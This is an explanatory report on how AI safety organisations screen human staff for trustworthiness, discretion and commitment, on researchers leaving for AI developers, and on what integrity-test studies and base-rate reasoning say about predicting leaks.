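# Hiring for trustworthiness and discretion in AI safety teams, and the loss of staff to AI developers

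## Why AI safety teams worry about whom they hire and who leaves

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Capabilities work makes AI systems more powerful. The two overlap because people can use an insight into how a system reasons to make it either safer or more powerful. Organisations that do safety research therefore care about the character of the people they hire and where those people go next.

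Luke Muehlhauser's *Building toward a Friendly AI team* (2012), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, stated the concern early and bluntly. Muehlhauser was executive director of the Singularity Institute from 2011 to 2015, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The institute was a small Californian non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky had helped to found in 2000, and it was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013 (MIRI, 2013). "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's name, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), for an AI whose design makes it benevolent. The institute hoped one day to host a team that would build one, though Muehlhauser did not think this was obviously the right course.

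### The 2012 hiring plan

Muehlhauser wanted people with about the mathematical ability of an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist. They also had to be trustworthy, altruistic, hard-working, unusually rational and deeply committed to reducing the risk from AI.

The reasons given for two of these criteria have shaped the subject since. Members had to be trustworthy because most of the work would be designing AI systems rather than theorizing about friendliness, and those designs could become more dangerous if they reached a wider community that cared less about safety. Members had to be committed because a hedge fund or Google might otherwise hire them away, "with all their potentially dangerous knowledge".

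Losing a mathematician to Google, however, is a different threat from losing one to a hedge fund. In 2012 a hedge fund had little use for a design for general AI, so a team that lost a mathematician to one lost little else, but Google could have used the design. One commenter made roughly this distinction, between a member who joins a team building unsafe AI and one who only stops contributing.

Muehlhauser conceded that the number of people on Earth who met all the criteria might be "very close to 0", so he proposed that the institute train some. It would find people with the mathematical ability, teach them about AI risk and rationality, and concentrate on the few who became deeply committed. It would then choose the most altruistic, trustworthy and determined of those and try them out for three months. The institute would therefore select for trustworthiness only after it had spent time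 and money on candidates, and presumably after they had learned something of how it thinks. As a remedy, a commenter suggested giving outsiders safe problems that resemble the dangerous ones and inviting only the best performers further in. The institute had already done something similar with its visitors. *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* offered them decision theory and other "non-dangerous aspects" of the foundations of AI.

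### What readers objected to

Much of the discussion under the post concerned mathematics contests, but several replies went to the hiring worry itself.

One reader called it naive to treat a move to Google as a loss, because a former member there would connect the two organisations. That person could tell the institute about problems inside Google that undermined its research, and could warn Google when it was doing something the institute thought dangerous. Another reader agreed, and thought most of the institute's chance of success lay in influencing whoever was more likely to build general AI.

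The institute was also pursuing that kind of influence. A companion post, *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers*, set out a plan to approach scientists whose work bore on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. The scientists it named included Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, which Google later bought. The institute also had links to Google. Notes published by Open Philanthropy (2011), a grant-making organisation, record that Yudkowsky planned to attend an AGI conference at Google to make connections for a future Friendly AI team. Two of the four participants in the institute's November 2012 workshop on logic and probability worked at Google, according to MIRI (2013).

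Yudkowsky doubted that outsiders could make an AGI project safe. In October 2013 he met Muehlhauser, Holden Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei to debate the institute's strategy. According to the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, he had never had much hope of approaching an AGI project decades later and handing over results that would make its AI safe. He thought the builders would have to work with a high level of concern from the start. If he was right, one sympathetic ex-colleague at Google would change little without a say in the design. The argument that departing staff can make a developer safer is therefore strongest for those who join early and rise to senior positions.

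Other readers worried that secrecy would hurt fundraising. One feared it could end the institute's funding, and imagined a donor who asks who is on the team and how the work is going, learns that everything is secret, and politely declines to give. A harsher critic observed that an institute with nothing to show would have just as good a reason to claim secrecy, and donors cannot easily tell whether an institute is hiding its results or has none. This is less of a problem where a few large funders can inspect the work in private, but it was serious for an institute that depended on public donations.

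In another reply, a commenter addressed the criteria themselves, arguing that humans evolved to follow conditional rules, cooperating in some circumstances and not in others. Good conduct under one set of conditions may therefore be poor evidence of conduct under another. The commenter had in mind the most extreme case, a person helping to write the code of a superintelligence, but the point also applies to ordinary hiring. A three-month trial shows how candidates behave while they want the job, before anyone has offered them five times the salary. Someone else in the thread suggested checking whether people who had held government security clearances abused what they knew after moving to private employers.

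Readers also commented on the shortage of candidates. One argued that an able mathematician might honestly conclude that the risk was low, or that the institute's approach would not reduce it, and the commitment criterion would then exclude that person for disagreeing. Another thought a highly rational recruit ought to be uncertain about AI risk and ready to drop the cause if new evidence emerged. An employer who accepts this wants someone who will still be working on the problem in ten years but would stop if the facts changed, and no interview question tests for both. Interest from outside recruiters varied even among the people Muehlhauser had in mind. A gold medallist in mathematics reported no calls or e-mails from recruiters in twenty years, while a silver medallist in the informatics olympiad had heard from many firms, mostly in quantitative finance and technology.

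### Trustworthiness, discretion and commitment

In Muehlhauser's list, "trustworthy" meant keeping dangerous work from spreading. When a reader asked what it added to "rational", another reader answered that it meant being committed to the project and not taking the institute's ideas or code to Google. But the post listed commitment as a separate requirement.

In this report, trustworthiness means being honest and reliably doing what one has agreed to do, even when nobody is checking. Discretion means keeping confidences. Commitment means sharing an organisation's aim of reducing AI risk and continuing to act on it after leaving.

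An engineer can be trustworthy without being discreet or committed to safety work. Suppose she joins a safety group on a two-year contract, runs every test she promised to run and reports her own mistakes. She intends to honour her confidentiality agreement, but over dinner with a friend in the industry she mentions a training method that her group tried for six months without success, because it does not occur to her that knowing about a failure could help others. When the contract ends, she takes the best-paid offer, which is in capabilities work.

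A colleague of hers is discreet and never talks about work to anybody. But he claims to have repeated ten experiments when he repeated six, and he has no opinion about AI risk.

A researcher who gave up a large salary out of fear of what AI may do, and who would go on opposing that danger in any job, may still be dishonest or indiscreet. He might leave an awkward result out of a report because it would weaken the case for caution, or send a confidential draft to a journalist because he thinks the public should see it. One LessWrong commenter came close to recommending such a person, arguing that the institute would surely prefer someone who lied to keep AI risk low over someone who told the truth at any cost.

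AI safety teams have reason to hire people who care about AI risk as well as being honest and discreet. A researcher who is honest and keeps every secret, but does not care about AI risk, can leave for a rival without breaking a promise and take with her her judgement about which ideas are worth trying.

In November 2017 Yudkowsky listed what a good AGI project would need, and treated these matters as separate requirements for the whole organisation. The list was later published as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. One requirement is "research closure", the ability to keep results within a trusted group by default. Another is operational security, which at the level he considered adequate includes screening all members as for a government security clearance. A third is commitment to the common good, which he demanded of the people in command as well as the staff. He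 also wanted a governing board that would not object if the technical leaders kept the means to erase the disks in case the board suddenly tried to give the AI away, a risk that careful hiring of researchers does not protect against.

### From hiring to harm

Sensitive knowledge here means results, methods, plans or access details that could do harm or help a rival if others obtained them. A bad hire causes harm through such knowledge only if the person learns something sensitive and passes it on, either by talking while still employed or by taking it to a new job, and a recipient then uses it in a way that does damage.

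Whether a recruit learns anything sensitive depends on what the organisation does. An institute that publishes nearly everything has little left to leak. At the 2013 meeting, Karnofsky asked whether MIRI should aim to build its own Friendly AI or publish research for everyone's benefit. MIRI did not yet know which of its problems were dangerous, and Muehlhauser listed this among the questions he hoped research would answer, in a 2013 exchange beneath Wei Dai's *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?* (2012). In 2018, MIRI made its research nondisclosed by default.

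People may also carry knowledge away for reasons other than money. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote often about the institute's plans, described a team that studies whether Friendly AI is feasible and decides to give up. Some members disagree, leave to start their own AGI teams, and take the dangerous knowledge with them. They are the members who still believe in the project, so a test of commitment would not have screened them out. In the later exchange, Dai added a less conspicuous route that involves no lying or breach of confidence. People drawn in by Friendly AI theory might grow fond of a problem for its own sake and keep working on it after it turned out to help AI in general, or they might find that it depended on an unsolved capabilities problem and switch to that.

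People disagree most about the last step, from leaked knowledge to actual damage. Yudkowsky guessed that if the key ideas and lessons leaked from a project that was otherwise on course to build a controllable AGI, someone else could use them to build an uncontrollable one with a tenth of the labour and in less time. He gave no derivation for the figure. His guess also assumes a project far ahead of everyone else, and he expected such a project to need at least a year in which its system was powerful but not yet safe. Muehlhauser was much less sure that a non-profit would ever hold such important secrets. He thought the chances were "pretty slim" that one would build Friendly AI before the rest of the world built AGI, or even meaningfully speed up progress towards AGI. Yudkowsky also said that people always object to withholding a result because somebody else will publish a similar idea within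 six months anyway. He plainly thought this a poor excuse, but it may still be true of many individual results, in which case a leak only makes them public up to six months earlier.

The risk of a leak can worry a careful employer even when harm depends on several uncertain steps. Suppose, for illustration, that each recruit has a one-in-two chance of learning something sensitive and a one-in-five chance of then passing it on, and that whoever receives it has a one-in-ten chance of doing harm with it. The chance of harm is then 1 per cent per recruit. If the recruits' chances are independent, the probability of at least one harmful case is about 6 per cent for a team of six and close to 40 per cent for a staff of fifty. Halving any one of the three chances halves the risk per recruit, so an employer who cannot judge character well may reduce the risk just as much by telling recruits less.

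### What "leaving for industry" means now

In 2012 the institute could treat Google as an outsider, because the field was tiny and most people who worried about AGI did not work for the companies that might build it. According to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), AI safety had about 400 full-time-equivalent workers in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, about 600 of whom did technical research.

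Many of them now work for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This move to developers was under way by 2017, when Yudkowsky judged OpenAI's safety research significantly better than DeepMind's, though he thought none of it applied to serious AGI. He wrote that, with enough money, he would probably found a separate organisation with whichever OpenAI researchers could pass screening. Amodei, who had questioned MIRI's strategy in 2013, went on to lead Anthropic.

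A safety researcher who "leaves for industry" may therefore be doing any of the following:

- moving from an independent safety organisation to capabilities work at a frontier developer, which is the case Muehlhauser feared;
- moving to a developer's safety team, with the same aim as before but a new employer, which may also put the researcher's knowledge to use in building its models;
- switching from safety research to capabilities work within one developer, a change that no count of departures will pick up;
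- moving from one frontier developer to another, with knowledge of the first company's unreleased systems;
- founding a company, as Amodei and other former OpenAI staff did with Anthropic in 2021, and as three people from the research group Epoch AI did in 2025 with a start-up that aims to automate work;
- taking a job in finance or elsewhere that has nothing to do with building frontier AI, so that the field loses the person's work but no developer gains it.

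## How safety organisations screen candidates

Many safety organisations and AI developers publish an outline of how they hire, and most of the stages they list test technical skill. They ask about candidates' motives at the start and again in a late interview. Only the British government explains in any detail how it checks a candidate's past.

### Application questions

Anthropic asks candidates on its application form why they want to work there, and says that it values the answer highly and that great answers are often 200 to 400 words long. According to OpenAI's *Interview guide*, recruiters and hiring managers discuss motives and goals in introductory calls, and the company looks for "alignment with our mission and values". Redwood Research, a non-profit that does technical safety research, wants "a deep interest in AI safety". Apollo Research makes a cover letter optional in *Research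 Scientist/Engineer (Science of Scheming)*, an advert for people to study how AI models come to hide their aims from their developers.

These questions are about commitment, but a candidate who lacks it can prepare for them by reading the companies' own documents, which show roughly what the companies hope to hear. OpenAI recommends that applicants read its Charter. Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world* sets out the company's principles, including "Put the mission first".

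Language models have made it even easier to write a good answer. In February 2025 Anthropic's application form told applicants not to use AI assistants, because the company wanted to understand their "personal interest in Anthropic without mediation through an AI system" (quoted in Willison, 2025). By July the company had relaxed the rule. *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* asks applicants to write a first draft themselves and lets them refine it with Claude, Anthropic's own model, though the company has no obvious way to check whether they wrote a first draft.

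Google DeepMind's safety team has tried to get candidates to screen themselves. It published a description of its research approach, mainly to attract people who were "broadly enthusiastic" about it. That should put off researchers who would be unhappy in the team, but it will not deter someone who wants the job for the salary or the access.

Discretion hardly comes up at this stage. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, did mention it in a 2026 advert, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*. Applicants had to understand that research on AI and biology can be misused, and be able to "operate with appropriate discretion". The institute put this under the heading "Mission orientation", next to a wish to work in the public interest, although someone can have that wish without being discreet. It did not explain how applicants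 could show discretion.

### References and personal networks

Candidates who are already known to someone in the field have an advantage before any formal stage begins. The best recent evidence comes from interviews by MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for new safety researchers. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from AI companies, non-profits, for-profit safety firms, think tanks and government. He wrote up the interviews as impressions, without counts, so readers cannot tell how many people held any given view.

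These employers most lacked senior staff who could supervise others. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of mentoring drops. Organisations therefore looked for people who could work with little guidance from the first day, and felt they could not risk a bad hire. They most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a strong recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they knew. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". They would have liked each fellow to leave MATS with a structured evaluation from a mentor, covering research taste (the ability to pick promising directions), speed, communication and independence.

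MATS does not list honesty or discretion among the qualities employers wanted. It mentions commitment only in passing, saying that an outsider with "strong mission alignment" may get consideration for a safety research post at a frontier developer. This is weak evidence that employers do not care about these qualities, because MATS was asking what it should train people to do, and a fellowship can hardly teach someone to keep a secret. Managers may also take honesty for granted until a referee gives them a reason not to. But if a mentor filled in the proposed evaluation as MATS describes it, the next employer would not learn from it whether the fellow had kept confidences.

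References are better evidence of trustworthiness than of the other two qualities, because someone who has worked with a candidate for a year knows whether the candidate delivered promised work and whether the results held up. Colleagues know less about discretion, since most of them would hear of a leak only if somebody traced it. Candidates also usually choose their own referees, so they can leave out a manager who caught them inventing a result.

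Frontier developers fill some safety posts internally. MATS distinguishes researchers, who explore new safety methods, from engineers, who build those methods into products. Companies recruit heavily for the engineering posts from their existing staff, who already know the systems. Unless the company screens these engineers again, they have passed only the checks it applied when it hired them for a different job.

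MIRI used to rely on acquaintance much more openly. In 2018 it was looking for software engineers to join research it did not intend to publish. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote that interested people could talk to Buck Shlegeris, a computer scientist who helped with recruiting, or to anyone else they already knew at the institute. They could also attend AI Risk for Computer Scientists, a four-and-a-half-day workshop that MIRI ran with the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that taught reasoning skills. Anyone could apply or nominate a friend, but only people whom Shlegeris "arbitrarily" judged to be probably above MIRI's technical hiring bar could come. Recruitment was not the workshops' only purpose. The last option Soares mentioned was to "just try applying for a job". A summer programme had also brought in another 30 fellows and 6 interns that year.

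Soares expected MIRI's new policy of keeping research internal to make it harder to attract and evaluate researchers, because the institute would have fewer chances to try out collaborations with outsiders. The policy made recruiting through several days of conversation more useful, since it could replace some of that contact.

Long acquaintance is harder to fake than a cover letter, because most people would not keep up a pretence for years before applying for a job. But it can create the agreement that an employer hopes to find. Soares wrote that many people who were eventually persuaded by MIRI had at first thought its outlook weird, silly or wrong, and had changed their minds after months or years of its "worldview slowly rubbing off on them". He recommended that such people start reading MIRI's favourite books, or spend time with its staff and their friends. If a candidate then shared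 MIRI's views, an interviewer could not easily tell whether the candidate had weighed the arguments or absorbed the opinions of new friends.

### Work tests

Most applicants then take a work test. METR, a Californian non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, may set a code screen, take-home tests and technical interviews, and it pays applicants for the work tests, according to METR's *Careers*. Apollo sets a take-home test of about two and a half hours, followed by three technical interviews on tasks close to the job. At UK AISI, a specialist discusses the take-home answer with the candidate in a later interview.

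These exercises measure skill and reveal little about trustworthiness. A candidate alone at home could get a friend to do the test, though UK AISI's follow-up interview would probably expose anyone who could not explain the answer. The interview would not expose a candidate who understood every line but spent six hours on a test meant to take two and a half, and that candidate would look unusually good. Judging by the employers' descriptions, none of the tests requires candidates to keep anything confidential after the hiring round.

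### Interviews about values

Anthropic's interview about values is the best documented, mainly through journalists' reporting. Every candidate has a "culture interview" with an employee nominated to conduct it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero as a result. Others remembered a more general question about safety decisions that could cost revenue. A former employee said the questions vary because interviewers receive suggestions but no full script. Interviewers also ask candidates to describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it.

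The stock question about commitment is hypothetical, so a candidate gives nothing up by answering well, and it is now public, so candidates can rehearse. Some applicants to AI companies pay thousands of dollars for private coaching or for mock interviews with engineers from leading firms, according to Axios, citing Bloomberg. The question is also about feelings, which may not predict actions. Someone who would be miserable to lose a fortune might still vote to stop a dangerous project, and someone who would be cheerful about the loss might find reasons to carry on.

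The question about a moral quandary comes closer to testing trustworthiness because it concerns something the candidate did. But the candidate chooses which story to tell and is often the only person in the room who knows what happened. Someone who falsified a report in one job and owned up to a small billing error in another will talk about the billing error.

A source told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. Those employees must have passed a culture interview, since his sister Daniela, the company's president, has said that Anthropic has held one since its first day. Two former employees said the stock question had not always been part of the interview, but posts on Blind, a site where workers write anonymously about employers, show that candidates were getting it in 2025.

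Other organisations say less about this stage. METR lists "behavioral interviews" without describing them. UK AISI uses its behavioural interview to assess communication, judgement and teamwork. OpenAI's final round is four to six hours of interviews, which focus on the candidate's field but also assess communication and collaboration. Apollo Research's final round ends with an interview with its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn. In *Careers at Apollo*, the organisation describes itself as "mission-driven" and "truth-seeking", but it does not explain how Hobbhahn or anyone else checks candidates for either quality.

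### Trial periods

METR's hiring process now usually ends with a paid trial of about two days in its office. A general-interest notice first created in January 2023, and still among its current postings (METR, 2026), describes an ideal trial of one to four weeks. MIRI's 2012 plan allowed three months for a trial.

A trial could in principle reveal any of the three qualities. Two days are enough to see whether someone can do the work and is pleasant to work with, but they reveal little about whether the person keeps promises when nobody is checking, because somebody is nearly always checking during a trial. Hiring managers told MATS they had a similar difficulty judging skill, since even a three-month fellowship was often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who did well only under close supervision. Some of the same employers also asked for shorter trials of four weeks,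 because they could then assess four or five times as many candidates.

Like MIRI's 2012 plan, a longer trial on real research has the drawback that candidates learn sensitive information before the employer has chosen them. Exercises that involve nothing sensitive avoid this, but they give candidates no chance to show discretion.

### Background checks and security clearance

OpenAI states in a recruitment notice for its safety training team that it runs background checks within the law and will consider qualified people with criminal records. It may also ask for references after the final interviews. Anthropic and METR describe their hiring stages on their careers pages but do not mention background checks. Apollo's advert does not mention them either. Redwood's careers page describes what it looks for in candidates but not how it selects them.

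This is a notable gap for METR and Apollo, because both test developers' models before release and so hold other companies' secrets. In a job advert, METR describes its staff as "reliable partners who handle confidential information with care", but it does not explain how it judges whether a candidate will be one. Employers may run checks that they do not advertise, perhaps to avoid showing candidates how to pass them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which organisations check carefully in private and which do not check at all.

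For some posts, UK AISI requires the kind of government clearance that Yudkowsky wanted for every member of an AGI project. The levels build on one another, and the government sets them out in *National security vetting* (2024):

- Under the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, which every civil servant must meet, the employer checks identity, the right to work, employment history and unspent convictions, meaning those a person must still declare.
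- A Counter Terrorist Check adds a security questionnaire, personnel records from past jobs, spent convictions and the records of the Security Service (MI5).
- A Security Check (SC) adds credit and financial history, and gives regular access to secret material. Officials interview the candidate only if something remains unresolved or MI5 recommends it.
- Developed Vetting (DV), for frequent access to top secret material, adds a full review of the candidate's finances, taking a partner's into account. A trained investigator interviews the candidate at length and also speaks to referees.

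For the chemical and biological post, UK AISI required SC before appointment and DV as well, and made the job conditional on keeping both. Officials must review SC within ten years and DV within seven, which makes vetting the only screening described here that continues after hiring. The Cabinet Office also lists civil servants who were dismissed for internal fraud, or would have been had they not resigned first. It bars them from the civil service for five years, and officials check recruits against the list.

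Security clearance assesses trustworthiness and discretion mostly by looking for past dishonesty or for pressures, such as debt, that could make a person easy to bribe. A researcher who gossips about work would easily pass a Security Check (SC) if they were solvent and had a clean record. Developed Vetting (DV) might catch the gossip if a referee mentioned it, and would be less likely to catch a conscientious person who had never had a secret worth revealing but would reveal one on principle. The government's account of the checks does not mention candidates' views on AI risk, so clearance does not test their commitment to AI safety.

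The process also excludes many people for reasons unrelated to character. UK AISI says in *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* that it can hire almost all nationalities for technical roles and that not every role needs vetting. But SC usually requires at least two years of recent UK residence, or five according to the biology advert, and DV about ten. UK AISI's *Research Scientist*, an earlier advert for a post on chemical and biological risks, limited applications to people who could meet the DV criteria, which meant largely UK nationals.

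### Hiring for shared views

Fear of losing staff to rivals is one reason to hire for commitment, and the departures from Epoch AI in 2025 prompted new calls to do so. *Field-Building and Deep Models* (2018), a dialogue posted on LessWrong, gives a different reason to hire people who share the organisation's view of the problem. Its two invented speakers, ben and albert, both care about the risk from AI.

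Ben argues that a team working on something new builds up a long chain of reasoning that outsiders have not followed. The founders of a start-up make thousands of decisions based on this reasoning, so he thinks they must share at least 90 per cent of it. He applies the argument to support staff too, since a web designer has to know the organisation's goals well enough to picture who will use the site, and an operations manager has to know whether to spend workshop money on food, travel or better chairs.

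Albert worries that people concerned about AI risk hire too many people like themselves. He does not think an office manager or a grant writer needs to share their feelings about the fate of humanity, and he thinks leading researchers such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell can work out many of the key points on their own.

Ben's argument supports hiring people who understand the organisation's reasoning, which they can do without accepting it. He reports that MIRI's researchers particularly wanted people who understood their ideas and still disagreed. An applicant who could explain the case for AI risk and then say where it fails would interest Ben, but might do badly with an employer who wants passion for the mission.

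A reader of the dialogue warned about teams whose members think alike. The reader compared hoping for useful criticism late in an AGI project to hoping that outside explosives experts will turn up to critique the physicists' design for an atom bomb. Outsiders will not understand the design because the builders have kept it secret, so the team must find its own weak points and bring in the expertise it lacks. As far as this reader could see, MIRI had not been hiring solid-state physicists, who might foresee hardware faults, or psychologists, economists and political scientists. If the reader is right, the most secretive organisations have the strongest reason to hire people who share their views, but they also run the greatest risk in doing so, because outsiders cannot correct the team's shared mistakes.

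Someone else suggested limiting variety within each organisation and encouraging it between organisations. The dialogue's author had doubts about encouraging it between them. He compared the field to a start-up accelerator, which wants all its companies to agree on, say, ten principles of running a business and to differ on ten details of their products. This leaves open which beliefs everyone must share. One commenter asked whether recruits should have read Yudkowsky's essays, or only Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, or whether a record of giving to charity would do. The same commenter noted that someone who sets a high bar may be able to defend it only by pointing to years of thought. The author replied that experts in many fields are in that position, and that it was fair to ask them for examples and predictions. Applicants turned down for having the wrong outlook can rarely ask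 for examples or predictions.

Relying on trusted references can exclude outsiders even when nobody asks what they believe. A civil servant with fifteen years' experience who wants to move into AI safety has referees, but probably none whose judgement a hiring manager in the field already knows. A three-month fellowship can provide such a referee, but only if the civil servant can afford to leave their job.

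Critics also object that selecting for belief rewards people for professing it. One anonymous user of Blind, quoted by Axios, wrote that they had admitted in Anthropic's culture interview to being unhappy at the idea of the stock going to zero, and that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". A single post cannot establish how Anthropic scores such replies. But if interviewers do mark them down, the company is giving up some honesty to get more commitment, and it may not get the commitment either, because a less scrupulous candidate will give the answer the interviewer wants.

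Safety organisations do not test candidates' beliefs about AI risk for every post. In March 2026 METR advertised for an engineer to run its cloud systems and manage its staff's access to them, and listed "familiarity with the wacky world of AI safety" only as something nice to have. An engineer who controls that access could do a great deal of damage by being dishonest or careless with secrets, whatever their views on AI risk.

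## How well screening predicts trustworthy behaviour

The predictive validity of a screening method is the correlation between people's scores at hiring and their later behaviour in the job. At 0 the score is no guide to later behaviour, and at 1 it ranks everyone perfectly.

A correlation of 0.3 means that differences in score account for 9 per cent (0.3 squared) of the differences in behaviour. If scores and behaviour both follow the usual bell curve, an employer who picks the higher scorer of two candidates will get the one who behaves better about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for a correlation of 0.15 and 50 per cent for a coin toss. A supermarket chain that hires thousands of cashiers a year can gain a lot from a 60 per cent success rate, but a research group that hires three people a year would struggle to notice the difference.

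### Integrity tests

Commercial integrity tests come closest to measuring trustworthiness. In overt tests, applicants answer questions about their attitudes to stealing, and sometimes about whether they have stolen. Personality-based tests assess traits such as dependability, with their purpose disguised.

*Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1992) combined 665 correlations covering 576,464 data points. The journal version, *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, followed in 1993. About three quarters of the correlations came from service industries, mostly shops. The best-known result is a correlation of 0.41 between test scores and supervisors' later ratings of job performance, which is not the same as honesty.

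How well the tests predicted misconduct depended heavily on how researchers learned of it. The average correlation was 0.58 when workers admitted misconduct on a questionnaire, but 0.32 when the evidence came from outside, such as personnel records or cash shortages. Relying on admissions probably makes the tests look more accurate than they are, because someone who is frank on one questionnaire tends to be frank on another. Among existing employees who took an overt test and admitted their misdeeds at about the same time, the correlation was 0.99 after statistical corrections, which is too high to be a believable measure of how well the test predicts conduct.

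The studies most useful to an employer tested applicants and then waited to see what misconduct came to light. In these studies, overt tests correlated at 0.39 with a broad range of misconduct, including absence, lateness and rule-breaking, and personality-based tests correlated at 0.29. For theft alone, the correlation for overt tests was 0.13. Many thieves are never caught, which could make a good test look weak, but Ones and colleagues calculated that correcting for even very unreliable theft records would raise the correlation only to 0.20.

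Two decades later, *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) applied stricter standards and kept 104 studies, with 134 separate samples. The overall correlation with misconduct was 0.32. It was 0.42 when workers reported on themselves, 0.11 when other people reported on them and 0.15 in employers' records. The correlation with job performance was also 0.15. The correlation with leaving the job was 0.09, so integrity tests give employers almost no help in predicting which recruits will stay.

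Much of the later debate concerned the companies that sell the tests. Ones and colleagues had asked the publishers of all the tests they knew of for data, and most of their correlations came from unpublished material. They found almost no difference between published and unpublished results, but this is only partly reassuring because a company can publish its own studies in a journal. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found that the correlation with job performance was 0.27 in studies written by test publishers and 0.12 in the rest.

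In *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well* (2012), Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran objected that the new analysis used only part of the evidence and included scales that were not integrity tests. In *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"* (2012), Harris, Jones and colleagues read the analysis as confirming that the tests are related to misconduct, and attributed its more cautious conclusions to its limited scope. Van Iddekinge's team replied in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012) that only about 30 per cent of the earlier studies they could obtain met their standards.

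The two camps still disagree about how well screening predicts job performance and misconduct in general. They agree much more closely about serious wrongdoing that somebody else discovers, which is the outcome nearest to a leak. Ones and colleagues report a correlation of 0.13 for theft, and Van Iddekinge and colleagues report 0.11 and 0.15. With correlations this low, choosing the higher scorer of two candidates is only slightly better than choosing at random.

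### Interviews and work tests

Safety organisations rely much more on interviews and work tests than on integrity questionnaires. For years the standard guide to such methods was a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that many of the 1998 figures were too high.

The error lay in a correction for range restriction. An employer sees the later performance only of people it hired. If it hired only high scorers, their scores vary little, and the correlation between scores and performance looks weaker than it would across all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust it upwards. Sackett's team explained in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023) that earlier researchers had calculated the adjustment from studies that followed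 applicants and then applied it to every study. About 80 per cent of the studies had tested existing staff, whose employers had almost never used that test to hire them, so those results needed little or no adjustment.

The table gives the old and new estimates for job performance. In roughly nine out of ten workplaces, the true figure should be above the low end in the last column.

| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Low end across workplaces |
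|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

The new figure for integrity tests is still about twice Van Iddekinge and colleagues' 0.15, so the re-estimate did not settle that dispute. The gap between structured and unstructured interviews matters more to AI safety teams. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same planned questions and the interviewer scores the answers against a common standard. Anthropic's loosely scripted culture interview seems to fall between the two kinds.

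Employers can also predict job performance better by combining methods. Across every possible combination of five common methods, Sackett and colleagues found an average correlation with job performance of 0.47, compared with 0.51 using the old figures. None of these estimates covers honesty, discretion or commitment.

### The base-rate problem

Screening for betrayal is also difficult because betrayal is rare. The standard illustration comes from the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the machine that records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions. The example is a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, 10 of whom are spies, so the base rate (the share of people who have the trait in question) is 1 in 1,000.

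The committee gave its imaginary test an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that a randomly chosen spy would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee nine times in ten. It considered this better than a real polygraph could achieve. An examiner has to decide how suspicious a result must be to count as a failure. With a sensitive threshold, the test catches 8 of the 10 spies, but 1,598 loyal employees also fail. With a strict threshold, only 39 loyal employees fail, but the test catches just 2 of the spies.

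Bayes' rule gives the chance that someone who fails is really a spy:

P(spy, given a fail) = P(fail, given a spy) × P(spy) ÷ P(fail)

At the sensitive threshold, a spy has a 0.8 chance of failing, 0.001 of employees are spies, and 0.1606 of all employees fail. The probability that an employee who fails is a spy is therefore 0.8 × 0.001 ÷ 0.1606, or about 0.005, which means that roughly 199 of every 200 people who fail are innocent.

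An AI safety team of 30 is a very different population from the one in the committee's example. Suppose one member would deliberately leak sensitive knowledge and the test works as well as it does in that example. The table shows the average result if many such teams took the test.

| Group | Threshold | Caught | Missed | Wrongly failed | Chance that a person who fails is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
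| 10,000 employees, 10 spies | Sensitive | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| 10,000 employees, 10 spies | Strict | 2 | 8 | 39 | 5% |
| Team of 30, 1 leaker | Sensitive | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.6 | 15% |
| Team of 30, 1 leaker | Strict | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 64% |

The test looks far better in the small team only because the example assumes that one person in 30 is a leaker. Even so, the team would have to suspect five or six people to have a good chance of catching the leaker, or else accept an 80 per cent chance that the leaker would pass. If leakers were as rare as the committee's spies, the team would have only a 3 per cent chance of containing one, and on average about five innocent members would still fail the sensitive test.

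Ones and colleagues accepted that a test is worth less to an employer when dishonesty is rare, but they did not accept that low base rates count against testing job applicants. They argued that an employer with more applicants than posts must reject most of them anyway, and that any test with some validity will wrongly reject fewer honest people than choosing without it. This argument is reasonable for a shop with forty similar applicants for one job, but weaker for a safety team looking for a senior researcher, because only two or three people may be able to do the work, and wrongly rejecting one of them may leave the post empty.

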